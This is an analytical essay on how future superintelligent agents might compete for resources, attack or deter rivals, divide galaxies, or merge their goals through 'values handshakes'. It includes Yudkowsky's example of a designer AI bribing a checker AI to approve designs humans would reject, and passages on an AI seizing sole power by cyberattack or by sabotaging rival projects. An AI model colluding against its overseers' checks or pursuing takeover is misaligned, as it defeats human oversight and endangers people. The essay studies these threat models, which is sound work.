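In the contest models, the rivals already exist and face each other on equal terms. The first very capable agent might have no equals yet, and it might prefer never to have any. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their account of this situation the Lag-Attack-Defense model. An attack, in their sense, permanently disables any rival that has not yet put up a defence. The leader can begin preparing one as soon as it is able to act freely. Its rival reaches the same stage later and then needs time to prepare a defence. The leader takes everything if

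attack time < lag + defence time.

If the leader needs 6 days to prepare an attack, and its rival is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, the leader wins with 57 days to spare. If the attack takes 30 days and the rival is 15 days behind, the same 3-day defence is ready on day 18 and the rival is safe. A short lag doesn't guarantee safety, because even a rival that started at the same moment would lose if its defence took longer to prepare than the attack.

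Nobody knows these times for agents that don't exist, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into probabilities. In one example, someone expects the lag to be a matter of months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. This person puts a probability of 0.92 on either the lag or the defence time being longer than the attack time, and the leader wins in all those cases. The leader's overall probability of winning is at least 0.92, because it can also win when neither time alone exceeds the attack time but their sum does.

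They also treat each time as a bell-shaped distribution. With an average lag of 60, attack time of 6 and defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, the probability of a single winner is about 0.003. All these inputs are assumptions, and the second result depends heavily on them. Its standard deviations are only 3, 3 and 1, and tripling them raises the probability to about 0.18. Raising the average lag from 15 to 27, with the original standard deviations, raises the probability to one half.

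Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that long lags and slow defences are fairly likely. Their evidence on defence comes from work on computer security. If a system has a hundred flaws and attacker and defender can each find only one, the defender will almost certainly repair a different flaw from the one the attacker found. But if the defender can find and repair 99 of them, the attacker will probably have nothing left to use. Attack therefore has the advantage when investment is small, but the advantage may shift to defence as investment grows. Very capable agents would presumably invest a great deal, so this evidence is weaker support for a fast conquest than it seems.

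Whether an agent attacks depends on how it values the possible outcomes as well as on its chance of winning. Suppose a linear maximizer values control of everything at 1, a peaceful half at 0.5, and the aftermath of a failed attack at 0.4. It will attack if its chance of success is better than one in six. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, it needs a chance above one half. An agent with a bounded goal might value the peaceful half at 0.99 and the aftermath of failure at 0.9, so it would attack only if its chance were above 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accordingly list heavier penalties for failed attacks and bounded utility functions among the ways to keep several agents in power.

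More rivals also make conquest harder. A leader with a 0.92 chance of beating each of nine rivals would have only about a 0.47 chance of beating all nine if the outcomes were independent, and it would have to divide its resources among nine attacks. An agent that doesn't know whether it is the leader has a further reason to defend itself first, because an unseen rival may already be preparing to strike. This is the opposite of the earlier finding that hidden strength causes wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain the difference by their assumption that the agents can't bargain, in which case uncertainty about relative strength mainly makes an attacker hesitate.

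They defend that assumption by pointing out that the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. Binding promises would prevent this, but only if the agents could make them within the few days or months the race lasts.

### Lead time, self-improvement and coalitions

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the time agents take to become powerful makes no difference if it is the same for all of them. Bostrom argued that the pattern of growth does matter. He imagined a process that takes nine months to reach a turning point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes three months before its rival reaches the turning point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a different result because they treat a defence as either ready or not ready, whatever the attacker's strength. They leave open whether it would be more realistic to let the chance of victory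 depend on relative capability.

If it does, the leader's chance of winning depends heavily on how fast both agents grow. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both agents double their capability every six months. The leader is always twice as capable, which at m = 1 gives it a two-thirds chance of winning. If both double every month instead, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, and its chance is above 98%.

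Beren argues in a 2026 essay that whether there will be one winner or many depends largely on a similar comparison. To become sole ruler, an optimizer must be able to double its capability in much less time than its lead over its closest competitor. Its returns to self-improvement must also not diminish. If each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier, growth is exponential and a small lead can become enormous, but if returns diminish, the leader slows down and the others catch up.

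Beren thinks the available evidence points weakly towards diminishing returns. Developers have had to multiply the resources used in training for each further fixed reduction in a model's errors. Training a successor has commonly taken three to six months, which leaves time for few rounds of improvement in a close race. New chips and power stations also take months or years. But this evidence comes from AI research conducted by human organisations, and Beren allows that an AI might improve much faster by learning new skills without retraining or by rewriting the software around itself.

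A large lead in intelligence must also become a lead in power before the rivals catch up. Beren considers a cyberattack the quickest route, because an intruder could delete a competitor's models or quietly corrupt their training. He thinks computer security generally favours the defender, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it favours the attacker. Beren still suspects a superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. A biological attack on the people who run rival projects might take weeks or months to prepare. Gaining enough political influence or money to shut rivals down would probably take too long if they were only months behind.

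The leader might overwhelm its rivals without attacking them, because an agent with more resources can build more factories and computers and so grow faster. Large human organisations eventually lose efficiency because their members pursue their own interests and communicate slowly. Beren expects AGIs to suffer much less from either problem, which would let the largest of them keep growing for longer.

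He thinks a coalition would stop it. He compares the situation to strategy games in which players build empires. A human who gets ahead of computer opponents usually stays ahead, but one who gets ahead of other humans faces an alliance, because they can see that they will lose if the lead goes unchecked. Under the contest formula, a leader one and a half times as strong as each of three rivals has a 60% chance against any one of them at m = 1, but only a 33% chance if they pool their strength. At m = 10, its chance is 98% against one rival and about 0.1% against all three together. High decisiveness favours the stronger side, which may be the coalition rather than the leader.

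In Beren's experience of such games, the players tend to form two blocs of nearly equal strength that fight until the end. Many agents survive, but they spend their resources on the war. He adds that the games are usually zero-sum, unlike competition between agents that want matter and energy. Linear maximizers would therefore have a reason to stop fighting that the players lack.

### Inside one solar system

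Agents that share a planet can reach each other almost at once. Moving into space doesn't immediately change this, and the competition for the Sun's energy may favour whoever starts first. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a race to build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting a star. The collectors power the mining of material for more collectors, so the swarm grows slowly at first and then very quickly. In one published plan, 99% of the mining takes place in the last 4 of 31 years. If two agents followed such a plan and one had a small head start, that agent would at one point, after about 36 years, have roughly five times as much energy as the other. At m = 1, and if both spent the same fraction of their energy on fighting, it would then have a five-sixths chance of winning a war.

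By the same essay's estimate, an agent that began four years after the growth took hold would need about 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. Owners of neighbouring swarms could also take each other's sunlight by building closer to the Sun, so each would have a reason to keep moving inward until its collectors overheated. Several owners therefore probably could not share one star for long, according to the essay.

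One reader objected that competitors with the necessary technology would never let a rival start years ahead of them, since they would all be racing to expand their industry. The reply was that an agent trailing on Earth might move into space while stronger ones were still investing at home. The essay's estimates of construction time are also largely its author's judgement, but the sunlight problem doesn't depend on those estimates. A share of a star's output is hard to secure when anyone can build in front of it, so q, the part of an agent's output that others can't reach, may be low here.

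Attackers seem to have an advantage close to Earth today. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz 2025) argues that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack, not passive fortification. Kleitz thinks this makes striking first more tempting but doesn't make war inevitable, because states can still rely on deterrence and arms control. The paper is about rival states, whose satellites follow predictable paths a fraction of a light-second from the ground, whereas an attacker operating between galaxies has to use information millions of years old.

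### Between galaxies

Rob Wiblin, of the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours, set out the case for defence in 2026, drawing on an analysis by Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines two civilizations that each use the energy of an entire galaxy and have nothing left to invent. They are 2.5 million light-years apart, the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda, which is very close by intergalactic standards.

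The attacker could use lasers, which give no warning because nothing travels faster than light. Wiblin supposes that a whole galaxy's collectors could together deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so by Wiblin's own figures this would take about a millisecond, though he says a few microseconds. Lasers are hard to aim at this distance because the attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after five million years, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

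Projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but they are slower than light and so give warning. A projectile launched at 90% of the speed of light arrives more than a quarter of a million years after the light from its launch. Instead of destroying it, the defender can use a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, after which it will almost certainly fly on through empty space. Invasion fleets do even worse, because they have to carry the means to slow down, their braking is visible for thousands of years, and they arrive where the defender has all its industry and they have none.

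A careful defender would therefore take its stars apart and scatter the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, each with its own fuel. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain. Even a pure paperclip maximizer would make more paperclips by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading another. He expects a stable division in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first.

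A rough calculation shows how few resources it could take to defend such a division. Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender to win, and then captures whatever the defender didn't spend on defence. If the defender spends a fraction x of its galaxy on defence, the attacker has to spend kx to capture 1 − x, so attacking is unprofitable once x is at least 1/(1 + k). Each agent therefore has to spend half of its resources on defence if k = 1, but only about 1% if k = 100. Additional rivals don't raise this threshold, because a coalition would have to spend as much in total as a single attacker and then share what it captured.

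The rule protects an agent only from attackers who want its resources. Wiblin makes an exception for an attacker that values destroying the other side for its own sake, although such a war would be visible across the universe and might bring in third parties. He also excludes young civilizations and those clustered around stars and planets, because a surprise attack could cripple them using few resources.

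*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous and unreviewed critique, disputes several steps but accepts that defence probably has the advantage. One objection is that laser beams spread out. The standard formula for beam spread supports this objection, since light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a region tens of millions of kilometres across by the time it reached the other galaxy. Hitting a spot a few hundred kilometres wide would take an array about as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Such an array is much smaller than the critique claims is needed, and a swarm around a single star could be that wide, so lasers remain a threat to fixed targets.

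The critique also denies that deflecting projectiles is easy, and estimates that it takes about 10²⁰ joules to deflect one with a mass of a billion kilograms. But at 90% of the speed of light, such a projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so even by this estimate the defender uses only about a millionth of the energy the attacker had to supply.

The argument can also apply to rivals of unequal strength, despite the more general complaint that it is circular because it assumes equality, which would be rare. An agent with a thousand galaxies could certainly overwhelm an agent with one, but at k = 100 it would have to use a hundred times the resources its victim had put into defence. If the victim had put in 2% of its galaxy, the attacker would use up two galaxies to conquer it. A linear maximizer would leave the weaker agent alone because conquest would use up more than it gained, as it would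 between equals. Inequality is more dangerous when the stronger agent wants its rival gone, or when the weaker one hasn't had time to prepare.

Distance may give less protection than the example of two galaxies implies. A projectile's warning time is proportional to the distance it travels. At 99% of the speed of light, it gives about 25,000 years of warning over 2.5 million light-years, but only about two weeks over the four light-years between the Sun and its nearest neighbour. Lasers also become proportionally easier to aim as the distance shrinks. If maximizers divided a single galaxy, their borders would run between stars a few light-years apart, and they would have to defend themselves much more heavily than agents with a whole galaxy each. The empty space between galaxies makes them natural units for a division that is meant to last. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry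 distant galaxies out of one another's reach.

If established owners are so hard to dislodge, the lasting division will largely reflect who arrived first. Wiblin expects the universe to be settled in a land grab over a few million years that fixes almost everything afterwards. Beren points out that if one AI could stop the others from launching probes, it would get most of the reachable universe without conquering its rivals on Earth. It would have to hold them back for a long time, because a probe plausibly needs thousands and perhaps millions of years to establish itself in a distant galaxy firmly enough that later arrivals couldn't displace it.

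## Merging many goals into one

Two agents that divide the universe have to keep guarding their border, which they could avoid by merging. Writers on AI call such a merger a values handshake. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* explains the idea with a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which humans have built a paperclip maximizer and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built a thumb-tack maximizer. When the two machines meet, both know that the paperclip maximizer would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, each replaces its own program with that of an agreed successor, which tries to turn the universe into a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumb-tacks.

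Alexander thought a merger had advantages over a treaty that gives each side half the universe. The successor can use every resource for whichever product it suits better, without trading, and it can meet a threat from a third party as a single force. It also has no neighbour to arm against. In the earlier model with a common pool and m = 1, two equal agents spend half their resources on fighting, and a merger would free that half for production.

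Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs in this position with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, because the people who act for a company have aims of their own. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* likewise predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions.

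In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if someone has tried to play them off against each other. In his example, people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the designs. Unknown to them, the designer is a staple maximizer and the checker is a paperclip maximizer. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that the people would want it to reject.

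Each of these two agents still gets its own half, so they don't merge in Alexander's sense. They act as a single agent only in that they don't miss an opportunity that would benefit both. This weaker kind of unity has an exact mathematical definition.

### Adding up the goals

A plan is Pareto optimal for a group if no other plan would be better for every member. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a merged agent that respects its members' preferences has to add up their goals. His theorem has three main conditions:

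- The original agents and the merged agent all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- They all assign the same probabilities to events.
- The merged agent prefers whatever all the original agents prefer, and is indifferent whenever they all are.

If A and B meet these conditions, the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs,

U = w_A U_A + w_B U_B,

give or take a constant that affects no decision. The weights w_A and w_B determine how much the merged agent will give up of one goal for the sake of the other.

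In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) proved a related result about two parties, A and B, who build a machine to act for both of them. Any Pareto optimal plan for the machine maximizes a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities. Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The machine can choose between any two plans at random, so it can also reach every point on the straight line between them, and the reachable points form a shape without dents. A Pareto optimal plan lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the two weights for which the plan achieves the highest possible sum.

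This makes Yudkowsky's claim more precise. If several agents with the same beliefs never pass up a plan that all of them would prefer, they will do what a single agent pursuing a weighted sum of their goals could have done, whether or not they build a successor. It is doubtful whether they will meet this condition, because agents may not know each other's strength, may be unable to enforce promises, or may make incompatible demands, and any of these can keep them from a bargain that would benefit everyone.

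The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each party's goal gets. Critch notes that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, although two nations would hardly agree to build it. Each party will accept only a plan that gives it at least what it could expect without a deal. The weights also depend on the units used to measure each goal. If a tonne of wire makes a million paperclips or thirty million staples, a successor that values one paperclip the same as one staple will make only staples. One way to avoid this is to measure each agent's utility as a fraction of what it would have if it owned everything.

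### Why unequal weights give one goal everything

Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, both have linear goals, and all matter suits both products equally well. If their successor devotes a share s of the universe to paperclips, it achieves a total of

w_A s + w_B (1 − s) = w_B + (w_A − w_B) s.

If w_A is larger than w_B, this total rises as more matter becomes paperclips, so the best choice is s = 1. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore produce a universe of paperclips and no staples. If the weights are exactly equal, the successor is indifferent between all mixtures, including paperclips alone and staples alone.

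Giving the two goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore can't produce Alexander's 60–40 mix. A successor with those weights would make only paperclips, so the thumb-tack maximizer would have done better to fight.

One remedy is to choose the split with the largest Nash product, the product of the two agents' gains from a deal. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product is s(1 − s), where s is A's share. This is 0.16 for an 80–20 split, 0.24 for a 60–40 split and a maximum of 0.25 for an even split. A weighted version, s^0.6 (1 − s)^0.4, is largest at 60–40. If the alternative to a deal is instead the earlier war, with its 0.7 odds, the largest unweighted product gives A 66%.

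The agents should use the product to choose a plan, not make it the successor's goal. Suppose a successor tries to maximize the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of staples. Someone offers to triple its metal if it lets a coin toss decide whether all the metal becomes paperclips or all of it becomes staples. The successor refuses, because either result would give it a score of zero. Yet both original agents would want it to accept, since each would expect 1.5 times the original metal instead of half of it. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the successor will sometimes refuse what both agents prefer, because the product isn't a weighted sum of their goals. If the agents instead compare plans by multiplying the amounts each expects to get, they will accept the offer.

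Another remedy is to choose the weights by lottery. The agents could agree on a 66% chance that the successor cares only about paperclips and a 34% chance that it cares only about staples. For linear goals, this has the same expected value as a guaranteed 66–34 split, but only one product gets made, as in the earlier lottery for the whole universe.

Critch suggests changing the players' utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the graph is curved instead of straight. For example, A and B could agree to value a share s at s − 0.01s², so that each extra galaxy is worth slightly less than the one before. Weights of about 0.5016 and 0.4984 would then give A 66% of the universe. But A would get everything if its weight were above about 0.505, so the agents would have to set the weights very precisely. The weights don't correspond to shares, and a successor with weights of 0.66 and 0.34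 would still make only paperclips.

### Regions that suit different goals

The all-or-nothing result depends on all matter being equally suitable for both products. Suppose instead that the universe consists of two regions, X and Y, with one unit of resources each. In X, a unit yields 4 paperclips or 1 staple, and in Y it yields 1 paperclip or 4 staples. If A and B each take half of each region, A makes 2 paperclips in X and half a paperclip in Y, for a total of 2.5, and B likewise makes 2.5 staples. If they fill X with paperclips and Y with staples, they get 4 of each.

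The table shows what a merged agent would do if its utility were a weighted sum of the numbers of paperclips and staples, for different choices of weights.

| Weight on paperclips | Region X | Region Y | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | staples | staples | 5 staples |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | paperclips | staples | 4 paperclips and 4 staples |
| Above 0.8 | paperclips | paperclips | 5 paperclips |

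Weights of 60–40 and 70–30 therefore give the same result as equal weights. Specializing also makes it easier to agree. If a war would destroy a fifth of each region, the winner could make 4 of its own product from the rest. With a 0.7 chance of winning, A could expect 2.8 paperclips from the war, so it would rather fight than accept half of each region, which would give it 2.5. B could expect only 1.2 staples from the war. Specializing would give each of them 4 of its own product, so both would prefer it to war. It also gives the largest Nash product, even though A is much stronger.

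*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes the same effect with two human ideologies that are equally likely to win control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate most of the suffering in them. If the winner takes all, each side gets either everything it wants, worth 100, or nothing, for an expected value of 50. But because the ecologists care more about large animals and the number of species than about the number of insects, the two sides could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that this is worth about 60 to each side. Such compromises lie above the straight line between the two victories on the graph of what each side gets. Halving both X and Y only reaches that line, since an even chance of 5 paperclips is also worth 2.5.

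A and B could specialize without merging by halving both regions and then exchanging A's half of Y for B's half of X. A merger can therefore produce the same division, in which each product gets the places that suit it best. As Alexander pointed out, the successor avoids the work of trading. In a universe with many regions, that work could be considerable, because the owners would need to find and exchange every badly allocated piece of territory.

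The agents could get the same result even without exchanging territory or building a successor. Suppose A settled Y first and B settled X. If each pursues only its own goal, A makes 1 paperclip and B makes 1 staple. If both instead maximize the total number of paperclips and staples, A fills Y with staples, B fills X with paperclips, and each gets 4 of what it wants. Oesterheld argues that agents need this kind of common goal to get the full benefit of cooperation. He is considering civilizations so far apart that they may never communicate, but which reason in similar ways, so that one's decision to help makes it more likely that the others help too. He says they should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utility functions.

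If the universe contains many regions and their suitability varies gradually, changing the weights no longer has such abrupt effects. The merged agent makes paperclips wherever a unit of resources would yield more than w_B/w_A paperclips for each staple it could yield instead. Raising A's weight slightly switches only the regions close to this threshold, so the agents can adjust their shares by adjusting the weights. The patches of each product would follow the distribution of useful materials instead of old territorial borders. Two ores on the same planet might go to different products, and the universe could be much more finely mixed than if separate owners had divided it into solid blocks.

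### When two goals can share one object

A merged agent doesn't always have to choose between goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but their goals probably conflict if there isn't enough energy to do both.

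Suppose there are 100 tonnes of matter, and it takes one unit of energy to colour a tonne red and another to shape it into cubes. With 200 units of energy, a merged agent can turn everything into red cubes, and it will do so as long as both goals have some weight. Both original agents then get everything they wanted. With only 100 units, each tonne it colours means one fewer tonne it can shape. It could make 50 tonnes of red cubes, or 50 tonnes of red lumps and 50 tonnes of grey cubes. Either way, each goal would be half satisfied. If both goals are linear, the problem of unequal weights returns. With weights of 0.51 for colour and 0.49 for shape, the agent would colour everything and shape nothing.

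An agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples usually compete for matter, because the wire in a paperclip can't also be in a staple. An exception would be an object that both agents counted as their own product. If a paperclip and a staple each took one gram of wire, a combined object that took 1.5 grams would save half a gram over making the two separately. If the combined object took more than 2 grams, the merged agent would do better to make them separately. Whether such an object is possible depends on what each agent counts, and a narrow goal may exclude anything with extra parts.

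Discussions of values handshakes often use an example in which one AI wants as many red paperclips as possible and another wants blue ones. They might agree to make purple paperclips, or to make 70% of the paperclips red and 30% blue. If the first AI counts only truly red paperclips, the purple bargain is worse for it than war. Purple can work only if both AIs give it partial credit. Suppose each AI values a purple paperclip at a fraction v of one in its preferred colour. A successor that weighted both goals equally would choose purple if v were more than 0.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a red paperclip scores 0.7 and a purple one scores v, so v would have to be more than 0.7. The 70–30 mixture avoids this condition, but the agents would have to specify it directly, because a successor with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would otherwise make every paperclip red.

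Two agents have no reason to merge if their goals are exactly opposed, such as making as many paperclips as possible and making as few as possible. Each paperclip is as bad for one agent as it is good for the other, so no plan is better than another for both. Even a war that destroyed half of the universe's metal would benefit the agent that wants fewer paperclips. Most pairs of narrow goals aren't opposed in this way. An agent that wants staples, for example, cares about paperclips only because they use metal it could make into staples.

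Agents can also share tools and infrastructure. A mine, a power station or a telescope may be equally useful for making paperclips and staples, so a merged agent doesn't need to build one for each. This saves resources even when the final products have nothing in common. Sharing the products themselves would change how the universe looks much more. If one object can satisfy all their goals, many agents could merge and fill the universe with copies of it. The universe would then be as uniform as if one agent had conquered the rest, but every agent would have got what it wanted.

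### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's weights are fixed. Critch asked what happens if the parties disagree about the world, know that they disagree, and have no further reason to change their minds. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. They expect the robot's sensors to show the cake with a red or green tint. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, and Bob thinks green is 90% likely.

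If the robot cuts the cake in half, each person gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour. Critch proved that no robot with fixed weights can do as well for both, even if it breaks ties by the colour it sees.

In a Pareto optimal plan, the robot has to multiply each person's initial weight by the probability that person gave to what it has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

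Critch argues that before the parties knew the colour, they would want to give more weight to the wishes of whoever turned out to be right about it. If they agreed to anything else, they would miss a bet that both wanted to make.

The effect can become very large because the robot multiplies the weights again after each observation. If A gave each observation a probability of 0.6 and B gave each a probability of 0.5, the ratio of A's weight to B's would grow by a factor of about 6 over ten observations and about 80 million over a hundred.

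With linear goals and identical matter, even a tiny shift in the weights would determine how a successor spent all its remaining resources. If it started with equal weights, it would spend them on the goal of the agent whose beliefs had predicted its observations better so far. Both agents might eagerly agree to this. If they disagreed as strongly as Alice and Bob about one early observation, each would expect to get 90% of the universe, although one of them would get nothing. Mergers between agents with different beliefs could therefore end in a single product even if the agents started as equals and nobody drew lots.

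This may not matter for very capable agents. If A and B could share everything they knew before merging, and if Fearon is right that they would then agree on the odds, they would have nothing to bet on and the weights would not change. Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's formula when the players have the same beliefs.

### Doubts about merging

A merger requires agents that have definite goals and can show them to each other. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which may contain no explicit utility function that a successor could combine with another agent's. The agents might be able to isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and have the successor maximize a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would still need to understand those parts well enough to set the weights fairly. Otherwise, an agent could get more than its share by multiplying its network's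 outputs by ten.

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether capable AI systems need to be agents of this kind at all. He treats intelligence as a property, like the ability to predict or solve problems, rather than a thing, like a mind. Working within limits on time and resources, a system might design machines or look for flaws in plans better than any human without having any goal for the rest of the universe. Language models learn mainly to predict text, which doesn't in itself reward them for acquiring power. Such systems would have little to gain from uniting. Drexler also thought that anyone who dismissed a promising safety plan because AIs would collude needed something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof, because some possible groups of superintelligences would contain a defector. But he thought that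 if AIs could benefit by cooperating, they would probably find the opportunity.

Drexler's objection is a reason to doubt that the future will belong to maximizers. It has less force once maximizers exist, because paperclip and staple maximizers with linear goals want the rest of the universe and lose by fighting over it. Whether they can trust each other enough to merge is a separate problem.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) doubts that any agent could be as unified as a lasting merger requires. It argues that everything we know about minds and political communities suggests they can't be completely unified. An agent without that unity would have internal conflicts, and practical advantage would decide them instead of the agent's values. However, nobody designed these minds and communities to pursue a single goal, so the evidence may not apply to a successor that two superintelligences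 had built for that purpose. Still, a successor spread over a galaxy would need many parts that act on their own information, and Dai's agency costs might return if those parts developed their own aims.

The ability to coordinate also comes in degrees. Agents might be able to verify one another's promises long before they could trust one another enough to merge completely, and some pairs would be better at it than others. Suppose that three of ten equal agents can read one another's programs and the other seven can't. The three might merge while the rest continued to trade under ordinary agreements. The merged agent could still do better by trading with the other seven than by fighting them, so the arrangement might survive, but it would be less secure. If the merged agent put three times as many resources into fighting as one of the seven did, its chance of beating that agent would be 75%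 at m = 1 and 90% at m = 2. The seven would therefore have a reason to form an alliance or ask to join the merger.

Gradual improvement is a good reason to doubt that many AIs will unite as soon as they become more capable than humans. It is a weaker reason to expect them to stay separate forever, because an ability that grows slowly can still become very great, and the AIs have billions of years to use it.

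Distance is a more lasting problem. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the most distant galaxies would take 55 million years to reach the centre as radio signals, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. In a trillion years, the congress could complete about 10,000 rounds, or fewer because space is expanding. It would also struggle to check whether galaxies had obeyed. A distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors, and it isn't clear that the others could ever prove it.

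Tomasik therefore thinks a bargain is easiest to make before the first probes leave. The parties could assign one another different parts of the universe, or agree on one "compromise payload" and send it everywhere. With a common payload, nobody can cheat by settling more than a fair share, because every probe carries the same combination of goals. But the payload has to keep those goals for as long as the bargain is meant to last, which Tomasik considers very difficult for complex agents that go on learning and changing for billions of years. Agents in galaxies that don't communicate might gradually develop different goals, and a universe that began with one merged agent could end up with many competing ones.

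## What competition without end does to goals and contents

Division and merger both depend on lasting agreements. Without them, the agents keep copying themselves, racing for unclaimed territory and taking territory from one another. This can change what the agents want as well as how much they own, because agents whose goals slow them down will make up a shrinking share of the population.

One prediction is that a world of endless competition would become uniform, because agents that put any resources into paperclips or staples would be outcompeted by agents that put everything into growth. The opposite prediction is that it would be varied, because even a paperclip maximizer would need many different minds to compete with its rivals.

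### Agents that only grow

Suppose two types of agent start with equal resources and earn 10% on them each period. One type reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on paperclips, so it grows at 9%. If growth compounds continuously, the faster type is ahead by a factor of e^(0.10t)/e^(0.09t) = e^(0.01t) after t periods. After 500 periods this is e⁵, or about 148, and the faster type owns more than 99% of all resources. Even if it had started with only 1%, it would own about 60% by then.

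The slower type has also grown enormously, and its small share does it no harm while there is unclaimed matter to take. But the unclaimed matter eventually runs out. An agent that began with one star system and grew 10% a period would fill 10²⁰ star systems in about 460 periods, and astronomers can see only somewhat more star systems than that. The paperclip makers would then hold about 1% of the total and could grow only by taking matter from others.

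In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that unregulated competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organizations while gradually eliminating every form of being that people care about. For example, the most efficient minds might not be conscious. He thought a singleton could prevent this by changing what competition among its members rewards. In the example above, a tax that cut the faster type's growth to 9% would stop the paperclip makers' share from shrinking.

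The economist Robin Hanson made the strongest version of this prediction in a 2003 mailing list post. He wrote that unless someone controls the whole universe, the only natural preferences are those that result in the most descendants. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources with little coordination.

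### A wildfire among the stars

Hanson had worked out a detailed version of this competition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumed that colonists want different things, or that their wants can change, and that colonies act independently. He also assumed that an oasis belongs to whoever reaches it first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

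Suppose each oasis launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives to found a colony. The number of colonies at the frontier then grows tenfold each generation. Some colonists could accept heavier losses in exchange for speed, perhaps by leaving before they had built as many seeds or by flying faster through the dust. They would still multiply, and they would pull ahead of the rest. The same thing would happen among their descendants at the new frontier, until colonists there travelled so fast that, on average, one seed from each oasis survived. As Hanson summarized the reasoning in *The Great Filter*, colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

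Frontier colonists would also put great effort into making their seeds tough. If the danger is the same in every light-year and only one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger lets one in a million survive. In Hanson's model, all seeds that leave the same region at the same time have the same speed and toughness, even if their oases differ. This uniformity is partly an assumption, because he gives all colonists the same technology and preferences.

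Hanson compares the model's frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. The frontier would leave behind abandoned mines and launchers, large amounts of matter that takes too long to exploit, and an occasional untouched oasis, rather than a universe full of one product. Hanson suggested that people might be living in such a region now, which would explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and no aliens.

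Slower colonists with different preferences might later use what the first wave left behind, and Hanson acknowledged that his model doesn't treat them carefully. A second wave traveling from the same starting point at 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached about half as much space at any given time, since volume rises with the cube of distance. That still leaves it a great deal of matter, so the model gives weak support to the claim that fast growers end up controlling everything.

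When the paper was new, Dai raised a related objection, asking whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, with each region concentrating its resources there and leaving its interior alone. In a March 1998 mailing list reply, Hanson doubted that the interiors would remain untouched for long but said that someone would have to work out a model. The answer matters because almost all of the settled universe eventually lies far behind the frontier.

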